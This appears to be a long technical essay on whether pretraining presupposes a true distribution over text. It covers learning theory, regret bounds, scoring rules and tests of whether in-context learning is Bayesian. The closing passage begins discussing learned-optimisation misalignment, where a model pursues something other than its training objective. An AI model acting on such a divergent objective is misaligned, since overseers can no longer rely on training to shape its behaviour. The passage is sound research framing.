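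*Pre-training under infinite compute* proposes comparing training methods on a fixed amount of data by their fitted limit, the loss they would approach with unlimited computing power. This limit includes whatever the method fails to learn from the data, so it can't be the entropy of text alone. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) fits a limit of 0.607 for text in models that also process images. It still calls this limit a conditional entropy, though it acknowledges that such limits are sensitive to the runs and the formula used in the fit.

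E is therefore best understood as a fitted constant for a particular kind of model, test text, context length and formula. It can still be a useful forecast of how low the loss will go for larger models of the same kind. A model that genuinely predicted the August 2026 pages with a loss of 0.25 nats per byte would show that the range fitted by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues was too high, but not whether those pages have a true entropy.

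## Can prediction be justified without assuming a true distribution?

A developer can measure a model's loss on new web pages whether or not those pages have a true entropy. Several theories of learning use only measurable quantities like this loss. They start from a finite population, a single sequence of outcomes, or a record of forecasts and outcomes, rather than from a generating distribution. People who doubt that generating distributions exist find these theories attractive, but people who believe such distributions exist can also accept every theorem in them.

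### Counting the possible samples

*Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) contrasts two questions about a machine that makes bolts: how many bolts in a particular box are defective, and how many defective bolts the machine produces on average. Only the second refers to a random process. Höltgen and Williamson's learning theory needs only questions like the first.

Suppose a spam filter gets five emails wrong out of a population of ten. There are 252 ways to choose five emails as a test sample. In 200 of them, the sample contains two or three of the errors, so the error rates in the sample and in the remaining emails differ by 20 percentage points. In the other 52, the difference is larger. With 100 emails, 50 errors and samples of 50, the difference is at most 20 points for 97 percent of possible samples. These figures come from counting combinations, so they hold however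 the emails were produced.

Training makes the problem harder, because the developer chooses a filter after looking at the sample and may choose one that fits it by luck. Höltgen and Williamson's theorem therefore covers every filter in a class at once. Take a population of l + k items with yes-or-no labels, and let any l of them be the training set. For each classifier α in the class, let v(α) be its error rate on the training set and u′(α) its error rate on the other k items. If k ≥ l > 2/ε, then

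μ[ maxₐ |u′(α) − v(α)| > ε ] < 9 × (2l)ʰ/h! × exp(−ε²l/4)

The maximum is over all classifiers α in the class, so the left side is the share of possible training sets for which at least one classifier's two error rates differ by more than ε. The number h is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that call an email spam if it is longer than some limit have a VC dimension of 1. They can label any single email either way, but they can't call the shorter of two emails spam and the longer one genuine.

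For a class with h = 10 and 200,000 training items, the two error rates differ by more than 5 percentage points in fewer than 1 in 7,400 possible training sets. With 100,000 items, the bound is greater than 1, so it is useless. The theorem also concerns error rates, whereas the pretraining loss can be infinite on a single token.

Höltgen and Williamson adapted the proof from one by Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, who bounded a classifier's error under a true distribution. Their central lemma becomes Vapnik's as k grows without limit, for the same reason that returning drawn balls to an urn matters less as the urn gets larger.

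In their version, μ counts training sets and isn't a probability. It becomes one if we give every possible training set the same probability, which they describe as an additional assumption and a form of exchangeability. Without it, we know that most possible training sets resemble the rest of the population, but not that the actual one does. A developer who picks held-out documents with a random number generator has a good reason to make the assumption, but Common Crawl didn't pick its pages that way from all the text in the world.

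### The cost of a biased selection

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the difference between a sample's average and the population's, however the sample was collected. For each item j in a population of N items, let Gⱼ be the quantity of interest, such as a model's loss on document j, and let Rⱼ be 1 if the sample includes the item and 0 if it doesn't. If the sample has n items, the average of R over the population is f = n/N, the share of the population in the sample.

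The sample mean of G is the population average of R × G divided by f, because the items outside the sample contribute zero. Subtracting the population mean gives

sample mean − population mean = [average(R × G) − f × average(G)] / f

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Writing σ for the standard deviation of G, we get

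sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Suppose a population has four documents, on which a model's losses are 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits per token, and the sample contains the first two. The sample mean is 1.5 and the population mean is 2.5. Here f is 1/2, so the square root is 1. The correlation is −0.894 and σ is 1.118, so the product is −1, which equals the sample mean minus the population mean. The negative sign means the sample makes the model look better than it is on the whole population.

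If the sample covers 1 percent of the population, the square root is √99, or about 9.95, so a correlation of 0.01 between inclusion and loss shifts the mean by about 0.1 standard deviations. The shift is the same whether the sample contains a thousand documents or a trillion, because the formula depends on the sample size n only through the sampled fraction f. If the sample covers 80 percent of the population, the same correlation shifts the mean by 0.005 standard deviations.

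Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. From a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between reporting one's voting intention and intending to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, an estimate based on reports from 1 percent of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would miss the true share by 0.05 standard deviations. A random sample of n people typically misses it by 1/√n standard deviations, so a random sample of 400 would be about as accurate. Anyone who treated the 2.3 million reports as a random sample would expect an error about 75 times smaller than the actual one. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox and summarizes it as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

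Random selection works so well because it keeps ρ at around 1/√N. For a population of 230 million, that is less than 0.0001.

By Baptista and colleagues' figures, the training data of Llama 3 amounts to about 0.5 percent of the text on the web. At that share, a correlation of 0.01 shifts the mean by 0.14 standard deviations. Nobody knows the actual correlation, because calculating it requires the losses on the text outside the corpus. Even its sign is unclear, because a filter against repetitive pages removes text that is easy to predict, while a filter against foreign languages removes text that is hard for a model trained on English. The correlation also depends on what one averages. As Meng emphasises, a dataset can be high-quality for one purpose and useless for another, so a corpus might represent English spelling well and medical questions badly.

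### Keeping up with the best predictor

Some theories don't use a population either. They concern a single sequence, predicted one token at a time, and assume nothing about how it arises. Nobody can guarantee low loss under these conditions, but some methods guarantee low regret, which is a predictor's total loss minus that of the best predictor in a comparison class.

Take several predictors and give each a positive weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Let Pᵢ(x) be the probability that predictor i gives to a whole text x, and let wᵢ be its weight. The weighted mixture gives the text the probability

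M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term wⱼPⱼ(x). Taking negative logarithms turns this into a statement about total losses:

−log M(x) ≤ −log Pⱼ(x) + log(1/wⱼ)

The mixture therefore loses at most log(1/wⱼ) more than predictor j, for any j and any text. With 1,024 equally weighted predictors, each weight is 1/1,024, so the mixture's regret over the entire text is at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. For a text of a million tokens, that is at most 0.00001 bits per token.

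The mixture predicts each token by averaging the predictors' probabilities using their current weights. After each token, it multiplies every weight by the probability that predictor gave the token, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is the same calculation as Bayesian updating, but a weight needn't be anyone's credence that a predictor is true. The proof works even if all the predictors are badly wrong.

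Suppose the predictors are Anna, who tracks heads, and Clara, who tracks switches, and each starts with a weight of 1/2. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, Clara's weight is 99 percent after ten tosses. Over 1,000 tosses, the mixture's total loss is about 12 bits, 1 more than Clara's.

Suppose the coin then lands heads ten times in a row. The mixture already has almost all its weight on Clara, who is very confident of a switch each time. Clara and the mixture both lose about 71 bits on these ten tosses, while Anna loses about 10. The theorem still holds, because over all 1,010 tosses the mixture is only 1 bit behind Clara and far ahead of Anna. But a predictor can have low regret over a long text and still predict one part of it very poorly.

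One can also choose the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret. The information theorist Yuri Shtarkov found this strategy in 1987, and *NML, Bayes and true distributions* (Grünwald and Navarro, 2009) explains it. Called the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution, it assigns each possible sequence the highest probability that any predictor in the class gives it, divided by the sum of these highest probabilities over all sequences.

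Suppose the class contains every predictor that gives heads a fixed probability, and a coin is tossed twice. The highest probability that any predictor in the class assigns is 1 for two heads, 1 for two tails, and 1/4 for each mixed sequence. NML divides these by their sum, 2.5, to give the sequences probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Its regret is log₂ 2.5, or 1.32 bits, whichever sequence occurs. Anna's rule gives two heads a probability of 1/3, so her regret can be as high as 1.58 bits.

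### Short descriptions and short programs

A total loss in bits is also the length of a compressed file, apart from a bit or two of overhead. In 1978, Jorma Rissanen based a theory of learning called minimum description length on this fact (Grünwald and Roos, 2020, *Minimum description length revisited*). According to this theory, the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of it.

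In the oldest version, the description has two parts. The first identifies a predictor and takes log(1/w) bits if the predictor has weight w. The second encodes the data using that predictor and takes as many bits as the predictor's total loss. The sum of these two lengths is the right side of the inequality above, so a mixture always compresses the data at least as well as the two-part description.

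Counting the bits needed to identify a predictor, as well as its loss, removes the reward for memorisation. A predictor that has memorised a file of a million bits has no loss on it. But there is a different memorising predictor for each of the 2^1,000,000 possible files, and their weights can't add up to more than 1. With equal weights, identifying the right predictor takes a million bits, as many as the file itself contains.

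The statistician Philip Dawid took a related approach to judging forecasters. *Present Position and Potential Developments* (Dawid, 1984) calls it prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". A forecaster has to predict each outcome using only the earlier ones, and is judged on the record of forecasts and outcomes. *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of a tutorial by Dawid, contrasts this with cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data and trains on the rest. In cross-validation, two observations can each contribute to the other's forecast, which can make a method look better than it is.

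In a pretraining run that never repeats a document, the loss on each batch comes from a model that hasn't yet learned from that batch, so the losses form a prequential record. Their sum is also a description length, because someone with the training program could retrace the run step by step and decode the text along the way.

Solomonoff's universal prior applies the same idea to every predictor that a computer program can implement. A predictor whose shortest program is L bits long gets a weight of roughly 2^−L, so the regret bound implies that the mixture's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most about L bits. Suppose an excellent predictor of text fits into one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. The mixture's extra loss over the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3's corpus would then average at most about 0.0005 bits per token.

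No computer can run this mixture, however, because no program can work out in general what all other programs will do. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, because the same program can be longer in one language than in another.

Any predictor that a computer can run must also do badly on some sequence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, mention a proof of this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The idea is to build a sequence of zeros and ones by running the predictor and always adding the digit with the lower predicted probability, or zero if the two are equally probable. The predictor then has a loss of at least 1 bit on every digit. Yet a program can generate the sequence this way, so a second predictor could get every digit right.

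### Good scores and honest forecasts

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting their actual credences. Suppose a reader is 75 percent confident that the next word is "sat" and 25 percent confident that it is "ran". If the reader reports a probability of q for "sat", their expected log loss is the cross-entropy between their credences and the report, which is lowest when q is 0.75. The algebra is the same as in the usual account of pretraining, with the reader's credences in place of the true distribution.

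Some plausible rules are not proper. If the penalty is the probability given to the wrong word, the reader expects a penalty of 0.75(1 − q) + 0.25q, which is 0.75 − 0.5q. This is lowest when q = 1, so they would do best to report a probability of 1 instead of the 0.75 they believe.

Another convenient property of log loss is locality, meaning that the penalty depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. When there are more than two possible outcomes, log loss is essentially the only local proper scoring rule. But Grünwald and Navarro call the choice of log loss a weak spot of methods based on it, because the best predictor by log loss may not be the best by another measure.

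In ten choices between two words, one model might give the correct word a probability of 0.9 eight times and 0.01 twice, while another gives it 0.6 seven times and 0.4 three times. The first model gives the correct word the higher probability more often, but its total log loss is 14.5 bits and the second model's is 9.1. Without a true distribution, we can't judge the models by which is closer to it, so we have to decide what we want the predictions for before we can say which model is better.

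Calibration is a different standard, which can also be checked from the forecasts and outcomes alone. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the events they give a probability of 0.7 happen. But calibrated forecasts can be useless. If a coin alternates between heads and tails, someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 before every toss is perfectly calibrated over 1,000 tosses but never helps anyone guess the next one. A language model that ignores the context and gives each token its overall frequency in the corpus is also perfectly calibrated on that corpus.

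The formula that earlier split the training loss into two sums shows how calibration is related to log loss. This time, we group positions by the forecast instead of the context:

average loss = Σ w(g) KL(p̂(· | g) || q(g)) + Σ w(g) H(p̂(· | g))

Here g runs over the groups, w(g) is the share of positions in group g, q(g) is the forecast made there, and p̂(· | g) gives the frequencies of what followed. The first sum is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The second is low if the forecaster sorts positions into groups where the outcome is nearly always the same.

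For a forecaster who always gives 1/2 to the alternating coin, the first sum is 0 and the second is 1 bit. A forecaster who always gives 0.9 to the side that comes up is underconfident, since events they call 90 percent probable always happen. Their first sum is 0.152 bits and their second is 0, so their average loss is much lower.

Höltgen and Williamson note that researchers can now guarantee calibration on sequences with hardly any assumptions, even within each of several groups. But this only ensures that the forecasts match the base rate in each group, and someone has to define the groups in advance. For text, the groups could be recipes, legal documents and computer code. A forecaster calibrated on each of these could still ignore everything in a recipe except that it is a recipe.

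### What "agnostic" means

George Karabatsos and Stephen Walker derived the NML criterion from Bayesian decision theory. Their derivation begins with an unknown true distribution, and they concluded that it is meaningless to describe NML as free of one. Grünwald and Navarro wrote their article in reply.

Grünwald and Navarro reply that a derivation that relies on an assumption doesn't invalidate an earlier derivation without it. They also object that Karabatsos and Walker inserted NML's penalty for complex models by hand. The same procedure could justify a penalty of zero for "Favorite Model X" and an infinite penalty for every other model.

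In their own answer, Grünwald and Navarro separate designing a method from analysing its performance. Some methods make sense only if one of the candidate distributions produced the data. For example, a traditional significance test at the 1 percent level rejects a true hypothesis in at most 1 percent of cases. If neither the hypothesis nor its alternative is true, the 1 percent no longer has a clear meaning. NML and cross-validation use distributions only as predictors and compare how well they predict the actual data. Grünwald and Navarro call such methods agnostic by design.

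An analysis of how well a method will predict future data needs an assumption. Grünwald and Navarro write that no method can be expected to work well if the source of the data can change arbitrarily after the last observation. The mildest assumption they consider for comparing two models is that the best predictor in one has a lower average loss in the long run than the best predictor in the other. An agnostic method will then eventually choose the better model and stay with it. The data needn't come from a probability distribution and could come from a deterministic process.

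This assumption is weak, but it is still an assumption about data nobody has seen. It also doesn't determine how long the method will take to find the better model. If the list of models is infinite, even agnostic methods can keep choosing the wrong one forever.

### Guarantees relative to a class

The regret bound compares a mixture with its own members, and the finite-population theorem covers only the classifiers in a given class. The "no-free-lunch" theorems of the computer scientist David Wolpert and others help to show that this limitation is unavoidable.

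Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate these theorems with a person who predicts each morning whether their oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any method that predicts from the previous days makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history. If all eight histories are equally probable, every method has an expected error rate of 1/2. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

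Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to giving the histories equal probabilities because this already assumes that past outcomes give no information about future ones. Under this assumption, two tasty bowls don't change the probability that the third will be tasty. Without the assumption, we can draw only the weaker conclusion that any method using data alone will fail in some situations where another method succeeds.

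They argue that this doesn't make standard learning methods arbitrary, because they also take a model or class of hypotheses as input. For example, empirical risk minimisation chooses the classifier in a class that makes the fewest errors on the training data. With 1,024 classifiers and 10,000 training examples, the chosen classifier's expected error rate is at most 1.9 percentage points above that of the best one in the class. Choosing the classifier with the most training errors would instead lead towards the worst one. So the method is justified relative to the class, even if every classifier in it is poor.

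This guarantee assumes i.i.d. examples from an unknown distribution, so it still assumes a true distribution. The regret bound has the same relative form without that assumption, but it applies to the loss on the sequence that actually occurs, not to the expected loss on new examples.

We also need a reason to expect the class to contain a good predictor. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we can't justify learning from experience without circular reasoning, because any evidence that the future will resemble the past is itself about the past. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on a reply by the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argues that every inference from experience needs some assumption, but there need not be a single assumption, such as the uniformity of nature, that they all need. Similarly, a developer can have specific reasons to expect next year's recipes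 to resemble this year's without assuming that all text has one true distribution.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this only postpones the problem. The specific assumptions need support from earlier experience, but that support relies on further assumptions, which eventually leads back to Hume's problem of induction. They also point out that method and model are hard to separate in deep learning. A language model's architecture, starting parameters and training procedure all affect which predictions it tends to learn, so it is hard to specify the model class relative to which its training would be justified.

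None of these theories determines what to predict in a context that never occurs. Two models that differ only in such contexts have the same error rate, regret and calibration record, so neither these theories nor the training loss can distinguish them. A Bayesian posterior predictive, the target in the research proposal Scientist AI, does give probabilities there, but they depend on the prior.

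## Do language models predict as exchangeable beliefs require?

Language models give probabilities in contexts that never occurred in training, and sometimes they seem to learn from the context. After a list of English words with their French translations, for example, a model can often translate the next word in the list, although its parameters haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many have suggested that it is a form of Bayesian updating, with the model's output as a posterior predictive. When the order of the examples carries no information, as with coin tosses, anyone can test this suggestion using only the model's predictions.

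### Two constraints on three tosses

Anna predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n tosses. She gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the third toss after either heads-tails or tails-heads. Her predictions are order invariant, which means that reordering the examples doesn't change the prediction.

Exchangeable beliefs also have the martingale property, which means that the current forecast equals the average of the forecaster's own later forecasts. After one head, Anna gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the second toss. If that toss lands heads, her forecast for the third will be 3/4, and if it lands tails, 1/2. Weighted by how probable she thinks each case is, the average is

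2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

which is her current forecast. More data will usually move her forecast, but she can't expect it to move in a particular direction. This follows from exchangeability, because swapping the second and third tosses can't change any probability, so heads must be equally probable on both.

A predictor that always assigns probability 0.8 to a repeat of the last toss violates both constraints. It predicts heads with probability 0.2 after heads-tails and 0.8 after tails-heads. After one head, its forecast for heads is 0.8, but its expected next forecast is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

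Either constraint can hold without the other. For example, a forecast of heads could start at 1/2 and move a quarter of the way towards 1 after each head or towards 0 after each tail. It would have the martingale property but depend on the order of the tosses, reaching 0.469 after heads then tails and 0.531 after tails then heads. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss and 0.9 on every later toss ignores the order of its context but lacks the martingale property. For coin tosses, a predictor that always satisfies both constraints is exchangeable.

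### The first large test

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The patients have no meaningful order, so the predictions shouldn't depend on whether the model fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first.

To test this, they gave models 50 simulated coin tosses, with a heads probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and sampled many continuations of 25 or 100 tosses. They checked whether the average outcome drifted over the continuation, and whether the relation between two outcomes depended on how far apart they were. For comparison, they ran the same checks on a Bayesian predictor that follows Anna's rule, and noted the range that contained 95 percent of its results. The models included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and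 GPT-4, all now several generations old.

With 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range, although GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. With 100 tosses, models fell outside it more often. They did worse when the examples were numbers from a bell curve. In the main comparison, with 100 examples and continuations of 50, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data described in words whether patients had a symptom and a disease.

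Falck and colleagues expected long continuations to be less reliable, because a model with a small probability of straying from the task at each step will probably stray eventually. If that probability is 1 percent, the model strays in 22 percent of continuations of 25 tosses and 63 percent of continuations of 100. The researchers therefore relied mainly on the short continuations, and the failures on the bell curve and the patient data are the stronger evidence.

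They also checked whether the models became more certain at the right rate. With more examples, the share of heads should vary less between continuations. This variation shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than for the Bayesian predictor, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few examples.

Falck and colleagues' conclusion that in-context learning isn't Bayesian is right if "Bayesian" means updating exchangeable beliefs. But their claim that a model with these violations doesn't follow "any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning" goes too far, because by the chain rule, the next-token probabilities of any language model are conditional probabilities from a single distribution over sequences. Even the predictor that favours repeats is coherent, and it would predict well if a coin's tosses tended to repeat. A list of zeros and ones on the web could be a record of coin tosses,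 a computer file or somebody's attempt to type at random, and a Bayesian who considered all of these possible wouldn't have exchangeable beliefs about it. But for the drug company, which knows that the order of patients is irrelevant, the violation is a defect whatever its cause.

### What order sensitivity costs

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) accepts that models violate exchangeability but argues that we should measure how much the violations increase log loss.

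Suppose that after one head and one tail, the Bayesian forecast for heads is 1/2, while a model gives heads 0.4 if the head came first and 0.6 if the tail did. If the Bayesian forecast is right, each of the model's forecasts has an expected log loss 0.029 bits higher than the Bayesian one. Averaging the model's forecasts over both orders gives 1/2, which removes the extra loss.

The general version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let b be the Bayesian forecast, q_g the model's forecast when the examples come in order g, and q̄ the average of q_g over orders. Then

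average over g of KL(b||q_g) = KL(b||q̄) + J

where J = Σ b(x) [log q̄(x) − average over g of log q_g(x)]. The terms that involve only b cancel, which leaves J as the difference between the two divergences. J can't be negative, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. It is the price of using one arbitrary order, and KL(b||q̄) is the error that remains after averaging.

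Chlon and colleagues measured the total cost for two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. After 256 zeros and ones, the models' forecasts cost 0.020 and 0.011 bits more than the Bayesian ones. With four symbols instead of two, the extra cost was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. (They first mixed 1 percent of a uniform distribution into the models' predictions, to rule out infinite losses.)

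With 256 examples, however, almost any sensible method gives nearly the same forecast, including one that copies the frequencies in the context. Short contexts are more informative, because raw frequencies assign zero probability to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet. With four examples of the four-symbol sequences, the smaller model's order-averaged forecasts were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequencies. This is good evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't identify a particular prior, because the forecasts were about equally close to a version of Anna's rule, which is Bayesian with a different mixing measure.

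Much of the order sensitivity comes from positional encoding, which represents where each token is in a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. When Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers on coin tosses without positional encoding, order made no difference beyond rounding error. With any of four common encodings, order had a small effect. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, restarting the position numbers at each example made the predictions vary about 21 times less with order and increased the loss slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636 nats. In another task, where it mattered which example came first, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats. Positional encoding violates exchangeability, but it also makes a model useful for ordinary text, where order matters.

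The extra loss from order dependence varies a lot between tasks and models. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, averaging over 16 orders of the worked examples reduced the loss by only 0.0023 nats. When the context instead contained pieces of evidence in no particular order, averaging reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token with Qwen and 0.0098 with Llama 3.1.

These results are compatible with the violations Falck and colleagues found. Chlon and colleagues scored single predictions after data they supplied, while in the earlier tests the models' own outputs became part of the context. An extra loss of 0.02 bits per toss is negligible for one prediction but adds up to 2 bits over 100 tosses. The drug company needs whole continuations to be right, so a low average loss on the next patient wouldn't be enough.

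### Answering the same question again and again

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested the martingale property on multiple-choice questions. They instructed a model to answer the same question many times in a single list, one letter per line, and recorded the exact probabilities of the options at each line. If the martingale property held, the average probability of each option would be the same at every line.

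The average drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues compare this drift to the early steps that statisticians discard from a simulation. But a steady average is a weaker condition than the martingale property. If the predictor that favours repeats starts at 1/2, its average forecast stays at 1/2, yet it violates the martingale property after the first toss.

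They tried two remedies on Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B. One was to collect a few independent answers in the ordinary way and put them at the start of the list. The other was to fine-tune the model with a loss that pushes its earlier forecasts to match its later ones, while holding the later ones fixed. Both remedies reduced the drift, and they worked best together.

Forecasts that drifted less weren't always more accurate. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama 3.1 was right 78 percent of the time when asked once in the ordinary way. When it answered repeatedly without any starting answers, the forecasts it settled on were right only 50 percent of the time. With five starting answers, accuracy returned to 78 percent.

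The effect on calibration was also mixed. Kim and colleagues measured the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. On the commonsense questions, fine-tuning with five starting answers reduced the gap from 0.107 to 0.067. On a set of science questions, fine-tuning with one starting answer increased it from 0.125 to 0.194. As they acknowledge, the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian prediction but doesn't guarantee calibration.

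The fine-tuning also limits what we can infer about pretraining from this result. The new loss rewards agreement between a model's own forecasts, so any coherence it adds comes from that reward, and the model may not have learned it from text.

### Training on exchangeable sequences

Researchers can also create data for which the best possible predictor is known to be Bayesian. Suppose that for each training sequence they pick a new θ, uniformly between 0 and 1, and repeatedly toss a coin with that probability of heads. Of the sequences that begin with heads, 2/3 have heads on the second toss, so a model minimises its loss there by predicting 2/3, as Anna does. Minimising the loss leads to the posterior predictive, even though neither θ nor Bayes' rule appears in the loss, because the posterior predictive is the conditional frequency across many such sequences.

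In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) trained transformers on data of this kind. With unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training, such a model would be the posterior predictive. Real models only approximate it, so the researchers looked for a way to identify which beliefs the trained networks correspond to.

Single forecasts can't settle this, because someone certain that θ is 1/2 and someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss. In de Finetti's theorem, θ is the long-run frequency of heads, so Aswadi and colleagues gave a model 32 tosses, five of them heads, had it generate many long continuations, and calculated the share of heads in each completed sequence. These shares had almost the same distribution as the correct Bayesian posterior for θ. When the model was given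 no tosses, the shares were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, like the prior used in training.

The models' beliefs also depended on the number of different tasks in the training data. When Aswadi and colleagues drew the training sequences from only a few fixed values of θ (or its equivalent in other tasks), the models' beliefs matched that short list. When the list was long, the models predicted as if values outside it were also possible, although using only the listed values would have given a lower expected loss. So even when researchers set the generating distribution, a trained model may be closer to the posterior predictive of a different distribution.

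The method relies on the model being close to exchangeable, which is hard to verify. On unfamiliar regression problems, the recovered beliefs matched neither the short list nor the wider prior. Aswadi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model or the method caused the mismatch, and they say it is unknown whether the method would work for language models.

In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Can Naturally Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to build exchangeability into the network. They treated documents or question-and-answer pairs as exchangeable, but not the tokens inside them. They tried adding reordered copies of the training data, penalising order sensitivity, and changing the attention mask, which controls which earlier items the network can use for each prediction. Changing the mask worked best in their artificial examples, giving much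 better estimates of the posterior with 41 times fewer parameters.

Hongseok Namkoong, who worked on that project, also worked on a later paper showing that the optimism about such designs was excessive. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that several recently proposed transformers for exchangeable sequences can't guarantee exchangeability. In the paper's experiments, custom designs sometimes did much worse than the standard mask, which lets each prediction use everything before it.

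It is easier to leave the model unchanged and average its predictions over shuffled contexts, as Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) do in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*. Averaging over every order would make the result order-invariant, but it wouldn't ensure the martingale property. Their method measures the model's uncertainty by filling in answers to extra questions, so they also restrict it to questions that leave the original forecast nearly unchanged on average.

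### Topics inside ordinary models

If a model averages over hypotheses about its context, its internal activity might contain information about those hypotheses. *Deep de Finetti* (Zhang, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find such information. It concedes that text isn't exchangeable but argues that a document's topics depend little on word order.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model called latent Dirichlet allocation to a collection of documents. This model ignores word order and treats each document's words as drawn from a mixture of topics, such as 70 percent sport and 30 percent politics. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each document's mixture from a language model's internal activity.

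Training on text makes topics easier to identify from the network's activity. With 20 topics, the probe identified the main topic of online newsgroup posts 61 percent of the time from GPT-2's activity, compared with 27 percent from an untrained copy of the network. On Wikipedia articles, the figures were 87 percent and 58 percent.

This is weaker evidence for Bayesian inference than the title suggests. The "correct" mixtures for real text came from another statistical model, not from knowledge of how people wrote the documents. On artificial documents, a simple table of word representations trained directly to predict topics did slightly better than the transformer (86 percent versus 83), so individual words are enough to predict most of the answer. A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use in its predictions.

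Chlon and colleagues addressed this last problem for coin tosses. They took two contexts with different counts of heads and copied part of Qwen's internal activity from one to the other. This moved the prediction 88 percent of the way to its value in the source context, while copying a random part of the same size had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to use the counts, as a Bayesian predictor would, although other methods use counts too.

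### Theorems and their assumptions

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) proves its theorems for a specific setting, so it need not contradict the negative experiments. In that setting, a type of task is drawn with a fixed probability, and then a particular function of that type is drawn. The examples in the context are independent pairs of inputs and noisy outputs of this function. Test tasks come from the same mixture as training tasks.

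Under these assumptions, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the function's value over the posterior. A model's expected error is its squared distance from this Bayesian prediction plus the uncertainty that remains under the posterior. Wakayama and Suzuki prove a bound on the distance that shrinks as training includes more contexts and as each context includes more examples. They also show that uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially fast as examples accumulate.

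Wakayama and Suzuki's network gives every example in the context equal weight, so the order of the examples doesn't affect its predictions, as it can in an ordinary language model. They note that if the examples depend on each other, the best predictor may be sensitive to their order and need a different network. An earlier result they cite, by Xie and colleagues, allows for order. It assumes that documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes at random from one token to the next and determines the probabilities of the tokens.

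Both results therefore assume a generating distribution. They show how a network could approach the posterior predictive if such a distribution produced its training data, but they can't be evidence that one produced the text on the web.

### Could a test reveal a generating distribution?

A clear violation of either constraint shows that a model's predictions on that task aren't the posterior predictive of exchangeable beliefs. The predictions might still approximate it well, or reflect beliefs in which order matters. The result applies only to the model and task tested, since a model can fail with numbers drawn from a bell curve and pass with coin tosses.

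A violation of exchangeability doesn't show that the training data lacked a generating distribution. Chlon and colleagues trained small networks with positional encodings entirely on data generated from coins with definite probabilities, and the networks were still sensitive to order.

Passing the tests doesn't show that there was such a distribution either. A calculator programmed with Anna's rule would satisfy both constraints without learning from any data, and the networks without positional encoding would have been order-invariant whatever they were trained on. Even a language model that satisfied both constraints perfectly wouldn't show whether chances exist, because de Finetti's theorem would describe its predictions equally well either way.

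## When is a predictor aligned with its training objective?

Pretraining selects a model for how well it predicts the corpus. On other text, the model may still predict well, or it may do something that only happened to give good predictions during training. AI safety researchers call the second case a failure of alignment between a model and its training objective. To apply this description to a language model, we must specify what the objective requires outside the corpus, which depends on the target distribution.

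### Red doors and blue doors

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced much of the vocabulary for such failures. It calls the training procedure the base optimiser, and the criterion by which that procedure selects a model the base objective. In pretraining, the base optimiser is gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss. The base objective is some version of low cross-entropy.

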